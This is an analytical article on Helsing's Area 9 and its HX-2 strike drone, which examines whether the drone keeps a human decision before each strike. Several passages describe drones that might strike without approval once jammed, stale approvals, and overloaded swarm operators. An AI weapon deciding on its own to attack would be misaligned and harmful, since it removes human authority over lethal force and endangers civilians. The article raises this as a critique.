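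Bordes leads Area 9, Helsing's research division. Accounts differ on when it began. According to Cliffipedia's *Helsing (company)*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, Helsing set it up in January 2025 for "moonshot" projects, and it was then working on an AI agent to process battlefield data in real time. Bordes presented it to journalists in July 2025 as a new internal incubator. Helsing "unveiled" it in Paris on 1 June 2026 (Helsing, 2026). Most likely the group started quietly, and Helsing launched it publicly once it had something to show. The January date is the least certain of the three, but the group definitely existed by July 2025.

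Helsing also describes Centaur as the "debut project" of Area 9, although it had confirmed Centaur seven months before the earliest date for Area 9. Either the project started elsewhere in the company and moved to the new division later, or Helsing is crediting Area 9 with work that Bordes's people did before the division existed.

In July 2025 Helsing had about 600 employees and planned to have 40 to 50 people in Area 9 by the end of the year. The division has its own budget and objectives. Much of Helsing's work with Mistral, the French language-model developer, takes place there. In February 2025 the two companies announced that they would build vision-language-action models, which take in images and written or spoken instructions and produce actions. An operator could then tell a drone in ordinary words what to look for. At Meta, Bordes had defended research that was not aimed at a product.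 Area 9 has more independence than an ordinary product team, but its stated purpose is to turn research into "operational capabilities".

Its next field is robotics. The RX-1, launched together with Area 9, is a sturdy robot for outdoor research that Helsing designs and manufactures in Europe, including the motors that move it. Helsing offers it to universities and laboratories as an alternative to machines from outside Europe, and benefits from having outside researchers test its hardware. The first two partners are Marco Hutter's robotics group at ETH Zurich and INRIA Paris. Hutter said his group wanted to work with Area 9 on robots that find their own way over rough ground outdoors.

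### Building first and selling afterwards

Arms manufacturers have traditionally waited for a government to decide what it needs and then competed for the contract, but Helsing often builds first. It had no contracts for its strike drone when it revealed the drone in December 2024. At the press day, its leaders said that traditional manufacturers spend about 3% on research and development, against 30–40% at companies like Helsing. The comparison is flattering, because a young company with few sales will almost always spend a large share on development. But building first does move risk from governments to investors, who lose their money if nobody buys. Reil argued that the approach was faster, and that Europe did not have time to wait for governments to hand out research contracts.

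Helsing also takes public money for development. The Swedish defence procurement agency paid for the whole Gripen project. In June 2026 Germany was preparing a €580 million contract for Helsing to build software that connects aircraft and other systems in combat, according to *Helsing lands Germany's €580M combat-cloud contract* (Stan, 2026). The software was a remnant of FCAS, a failed European fighter programme for which Helsing had once intended Centaur.

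Bordes told the students that Helsing develops its technology with France, Germany and the United Kingdom and reserves the right to choose which countries it works with. He also said it gives priority to Europeans, from its funding to its board. That is true of the board, but the funding is more mixed, since JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and a Canadian pension fund all invested in the 2026 round. A year earlier, Reil had said Europeans owned 80% of the company. After the round, Helsing (2026) said only that it "remains predominantly European-owned".

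### What Helsing publishes

Bordes now works under very different rules from those at FAIR, where publishing papers and code was normal. Helsing's news list from September 2025 to June 2026 covers products, partnerships, acquisitions and appointments, but no research papers, code or trained models. The only item about published research is his AAAI award for a 2011 paper. At the press day, journalists had to leave their phones and computers in a secure room, and Bordes could answer few of their questions about Area 9 on the record.

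Some of this secrecy is hard to avoid. If Helsing published its radar classifier, an enemy could test new signals against it until one went unrecognised. The case for secrecy is weaker for Centaur's results. Helsing could publish how often Centaur won, and under what conditions, without releasing the network, although even win rates might reveal its weak points. Some of the work may become public again through the RX-1, because researchers at ETH Zurich and INRIA normally publish. Helsing's announcement does not say whether they will be free to publish their work on this robot.

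## What does he say about human control of weapons, and does Helsing's technology match it?

Bordes argues that AI may help soldiers find targets but must not decide to open fire. He told students at École Polytechnique in June 2026 that this decision "must remain in human hands", according to the school. The French government takes much the same view. It rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons but allows partly autonomous ones under effective human control, according to a report from EGE, a school of economic warfare in Paris.

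Under most definitions, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets without further human action. A weapon with a human in the loop attacks only after somebody approves the strike, while one with a human on the loop attacks unless somebody watching it intervenes. Only a human in the loop fits Bordes's rule, because a person on the loop can stop a strike but does not decide to launch it.

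The HX-2 strike drone is the weapon to check this against. Helsing is supplying thousands of them to Ukraine at the German government's expense. The HX-2 is a loitering munition, an armed drone that can circle while searching for a target and destroys itself in the strike. It weighs 12 kg, carries up to 4 kg of payload and has a range of up to 100 km.

### An HX-2 strike, step by step

Helsing co-founder Köhler explained the sequence to journalists at a briefing, according to UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status*. Calibre Defence's *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK* adds details about the software from Helsing's 2025 press day.

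1. A reconnaissance drone or another source finds a target. The HX-2 receives the coordinates and a description, such as a main battle tank in position.
2. The operator gives the launch command, and the drone flies to the area by itself. To find its way without satellite navigation, it compares the terrain below with a stored map.
3. In the target area, the drone searches for the reported target. Its recognition software detects objects in the camera image and classifies them.
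4. The operator checks the target that the drone has found and confirms that it is the right one.
5. The drone attacks on its own. It can keep tracking the target even if the link to the ground fails.

The drone has to search because the report may be out of date when it arrives. Even at its top speed of 220 km/h, it needs 27 minutes to cover 100 km, and a tank can move a long way in that time. According to Köhler, whether the drone hits depends on the last three seconds. At top speed it covers about 180 metres in those seconds, while correcting for wind and any movement of the target. A person would struggle to do this over a weak radio link. Leaving this final steering to the machine does not break Bordes's rule, since the operator has already made the decision.

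In DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), a Ukrainian crew describes the same division of labour, in which the AI selects a target, the pilot confirms it, and the drone flies on alone. The crew's account is better evidence than the company's own assurances, and it means the HX-2, used this way, does what Bordes says it should.

Calibre Defence reported that Helsing could easily give the AI the decision to attack as well, but leaves it to humans for ethical reasons and because Western armed forces demand a human in the loop. A later government or management could therefore drop this rule, probably without building a new drone. The operator's interface already offers several levels of autonomy, as Barone (2026) reports in *Helsing’s HX 2 simulator at Enforce Tac*, although Helsing says that humans keep the authority to attack.

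Helsing's wording also allows more autonomy than Bordes's does. The company promised that an operator would stay "in or on the loop for all critical decisions", according to Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing involved in British Army’s ASGARD project*. UAS Vision describes the HX-2 as having an operator "on the loop", although the sequence it sets out requires confirmation. The phrase may be used loosely there, but read literally it would permit a drone to strike unless somebody stopped it.

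### When the link fails

The operator can approve a strike only if the drone can send its picture back and receive an answer, and jamming can prevent both. When Helsing (2024) unveiled the HX-2, it promised "full electronic warfare and jamming resistance". The commander of the Ukrainian crew, call sign Black, told DW that the drone was vulnerable to electronic warfare, as most drones are.

The defence publisher Janes concluded from Helsing's description in December 2024 that an HX-2 cut off from its operator could still search for, identify and engage targets. Engaging a target would be consistent with Bordes's rule if the operator had approved it before the link broke. If the link broke earlier, the drone would have to either abandon the strike or decide for itself whether to attack. Köhler's account of the sequence implies that it would abandon the strike, but does not address this case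 directly.

Supporters of more autonomy argue that the war leaves little choice. Scherf, another of Helsing's founders, said at the launch that electronic warfare had threatened operators' ability to act and that the HX-2 was restoring it. Oleksandr Kamyshin, then Ukraine's minister for strategic industries, argued in 2024 that a country facing a more numerous enemy has to win with technology. These are good reasons to automate the flying, which takes up most of a drone pilot's time and needs a constant link, but weaker reasons to automate the decision to strike, which needs one person and a brief connection. The choice is hardest when the target area has no connection at all, because requiring human approval then means losing the strike.

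Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, told WIRED in 2023, when Helsing still made only software, that there was no problem if its systems merely helped an army understand where targets were. But he predicted that decision-makers would then come under pressure to connect them to autonomous weapons. Michels (2024) quotes the passage in French in *L’entreprise allemande Helsing met l’IA au service des drones ukrainiens*. Lin's forecast has partly come true, since Helsing has built its own strike drone and connected it to its reconnaissance software, but the drone still needs a person's approval.

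The operator's approval can also become outdated. If a civilian car pulls up beside the tank after the operator has confirmed the target and the link has failed, nobody can call the drone back. Armies have long accepted that artillery shells cannot be called back either. But unlike a shell, a drone that has to find its target again without a link might mistake another vehicle for it.

Köhler's plans would make the approval apply for even longer. At present, the crew of a vehicle under attack can blind the drone with smoke during its final approach. A future version might wait for the smoke to clear and then attack again. By then, another vehicle could be in the same place, or the crew could have climbed out to surrender. Bordes's rule would seem to require a second confirmation, which a jammed drone could not request.

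### Target recognition in combat

According to Fiorenza in *Ukraine conflict*, Helsing's vice-president of sales, Simon Brünjes, said in July 2025 that Ukraine would not use the company's automatic target recognition, to avoid hitting civilian sites such as kindergartens. Yet the crew that DW visited near Pokrovsk in 2026 was letting the AI select targets. Either Ukraine had changed its mind, or Brünjes meant only that it would not use the feature without a human check.

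Black said that the software still could not tell whether a target had already been destroyed. Attacking a destroyed target would usually just waste a drone, but a burnt-out vehicle may have medics around it. A person can often see at once that a target has been destroyed, which supports Bordes's case for keeping a human involved.

There is little public evidence on how well the HX-2 performs. Early in 2026 the newspaper Die Welt quoted Ukrainian soldiers who said that many of the drones were unfit to fly or crashed soon after launch, and that few hit their targets. Helsing disputed this and called the first test results "encouraging". On the mission DW watched, the motor would not start at first, the drone had trouble connecting to the ground station, and the crew aborted the flight when clouds made navigation difficult. On the next mission, in better weather, the crew hit a truck. Helsing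 told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment, and did not answer a question about the hit rate.

The company's simpler HF-1 also started badly, according to Oleksandr Karpyuk, the unit's senior sergeant, but improved until it hit more than half its targets around Pokrovsk. The HX-2 may well improve in the same way. A drone can accurately hit the wrong vehicle, however, so a hit rate would not settle the ethical question. That would require knowing how often the software picks a wrong target and how many of those targets the operators reject.

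### One operator, several drones

Helsing intends to have fewer operators than drones. At the launch it said that a single human operator could control several HX-2s as a swarm, using its software Altra. Altra combines live data from drones and spotters into one picture of the targets and suggests which weapon to use on each. In September 2025 Scherf said the aim of linking Altra to another company's command software was "less operators and more drones", according to Janes.

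Automation probably improves the operator's judgement when they control a single drone. The pilot of an ordinary attack drone has to steer, navigate and look for the target at the same time, while an HX-2 operator can concentrate on whether the target is the right one. With each additional drone, the operator has less attention for that decision.

Swarm tactics make this worse. Helsing's *Altra Recce-Strike Software Platform* advertises saturation attacks, meant to overwhelm a defence by numbers, and attacks timed so that the weapons arrive together. The requests for approval are then likely to arrive together too. Suppose ten drones each find a target at the same moment and the operator needs 20 seconds to check one properly. The last drone waits three minutes, during which its target may move or the defenders may shoot the drone down. If the operator instead tries to approve all ten within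 20 seconds, each gets two seconds. People also tend to trust a machine that has usually been right, so after nine correct suggestions the tenth is likely to get less scrutiny than the first.

Bordes told the students that, as a safeguard, engineers can build interfaces that set limits and require several military experts to validate a decision. This would reduce the risk that one tired operator approves a mistake, provided that the experts judge independently. But it conflicts with the purpose of a swarm, because Helsing is trying to reduce the number of people needed, and three experts per target would mean thirty checks for ten drones. Requiring several experts makes more sense for rare strikes with a high risk to civilians. The published accounts of the HX-2 mention only one operator's confirmation.

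### Can more AI make decisions more ethical?

According to Prickett, Bordes said in his 2025 talk in Dubai that "paradoxically, putting more AI into defense situations creates more ethical outcomes." He reasoned that modern sensors produce more data than people can interpret in time, so commanders decide late or on partial information and make more mistakes. In his view, software that processes the data first gives commanders a clearer picture and leaves the decision with them.

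This is plausible for an individual strike, since a commander who can see that a building is a school is less likely to hit it. Whether it holds for a whole war depends on what armies do with the time they save. Suppose an army makes 100 strikes in a month and hits the wrong target in 10 of them. New software halves the error rate to 5% but also lets the army make 1,000 strikes a month, so it now hits the wrong target 50 times. Helsing advertises a tenfold gain in speed, although Barone notes that outsiders can hardly verify such figures. The faster army might also win sooner, or use precise strikes where it would otherwise have shelled a whole area, so more strikes don't necessarily mean more harm overall. Bordes's claim could be right, but it needs evidence from actual wars, and Prickett's account of the talk contains none.

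Bordes also pointed out that some weapons are already automatic. Patriot, an American air defence system, can intercept incoming missiles without waiting for a person, because people "can't physically analyze the data fast enough". He called such automation "robustly tested and documented".

The example shows that armies accept automation when they have only seconds to react, but it does little to justify automating attacks. A missile heading for a city leaves no time to deliberate and has nobody on board. An HX-2 may fly for half an hour before it reaches a vehicle with people inside, and the attacker chooses when to launch it. Patriot has also made a fatal error. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members after the system classified the jet as an anti-radar missile. The soldiers operating the battery had very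 little time to question the classification, and neither they nor earlier testing prevented the error.

In the published accounts of the Dubai and Polytechnique talks, Bordes discusses the dangers of AI only in connection with defence. He told the students that the speed of the technology was "dizzying" and called for care, but he does not comment in either account on wider risks, such as people losing control of very capable AI systems.

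### Who is responsible, and who may buy?

Bordes divides responsibility between the people who build a weapon and those who use it. "We are not the decision-makers," he said at Polytechnique in June 2026. He holds engineers responsible for making the system reliable and secure and for how the technology is applied, and soldiers responsible for battlefield strategy. A machine cannot share the blame because, as EGE notes, a robot has no legal personality.

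The division is reasonable, but engineers influence the soldier's decision more than it suggests. They determine what the operator sees, how certain the software's output appears, and how much effort it takes to refuse a target. A soldier cannot inspect a neural network during a battle and has to rely on what the manufacturer has said about the network's errors. Bordes seems to accept part of this, because his proposed interface would make engineers responsible for limits on what soldiers can do. Helsing also sells a simulator that is meant to teach HX-2 operators where the system is weak.

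The company's main rule about customers is that it will only ever sell to democracies, as WIRED's *A Battlefield AI Company Says It’s One of the Good Guys* summarises it. Bordes told the students that Helsing trusts France, Germany, the United Kingdom and their allies. The rule excludes the most obvious abusers, but it cannot control how a buyer later uses the drones, or what happens if the buyer stops being a democracy. It also doesn't limit sales to armies. In March 2026 Barone reported that Helsing had shown its HX-2 trainer at a security fair in Nuremberg, to an audience that included special police units.

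Bordes summed up his case for building such weapons in Europe with the saying "If you're not at the table, you're on the menu." He added that being at the forefront of defence technology earned Europe respect, which helped protect its democracies, and that Helsing was proud to have helped Ukraine with its drones.

This is a good argument against relying on imported weapons, but it is in tension with his rule about opening fire. If Russia let its drones strike without human approval and gained speed by doing so, the same fear of falling behind would push Europe to do the same. Bordes answers that European technology should reflect European values. A treaty binding every side would relieve the pressure more directly, if states complied and others could verify it.

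### Stable rules and the UN talks

In Dubai, Bordes asked for clear regulations that stay the same for five to ten years, because companies need to know what they may build before they invest. He said it was very hard to adapt rules to "something changing every month" and that Europe struggled to balance regulation with technical progress. But the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, hardly affects Helsing's weapons because it excludes military uses.

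Rules that specified particular sensors or error rates would not stay current for five to ten years. A rule that a person must approve each strike could last much longer, because it does not depend on how the drone works. So Bordes's demand for stable rules is compatible with a binding ban on weapons that strike without human approval, although Prickett does not report that he called for one.

In August 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), repeated their call for new international rules on autonomous weapons. According to the ICRC, they warned that the world was close to crossing a moral red line, "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reported their remark that even arms manufacturers had asked for more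 legal clarity.

The main forum for such rules is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member countries. Before its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a group of 50 states led by Ireland asked it to start negotiations, with 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft by the end of that year. Of the three countries with which Helsing develops its technology, France and Germany joined the group but the United Kingdom did not, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The United States largely wanted to leave controls to individual states, in line with existing humanitarian law.

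Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted a clear majority for binding rules in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention decides by consensus, so any one member can block a decision. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) followed the text through the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

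The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to work on such an instrument for two more years but no commitment to make it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Its president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoni, said the next stage should clarify which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can merely regulate, The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported. Stop Killer Robots called the result "watered-down".

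Løvold, whose organisation Lex International campaigns for a treaty, concluded that serious supporters would now have to pursue one outside the convention, as countries did when they agreed to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997. Russia and the United States never joined the landmine ban and would probably stay out of this treaty too. But France and Germany, two of Helsing's main customers, could sign it, and they would then be legally required to have a human make the decision before each strike.
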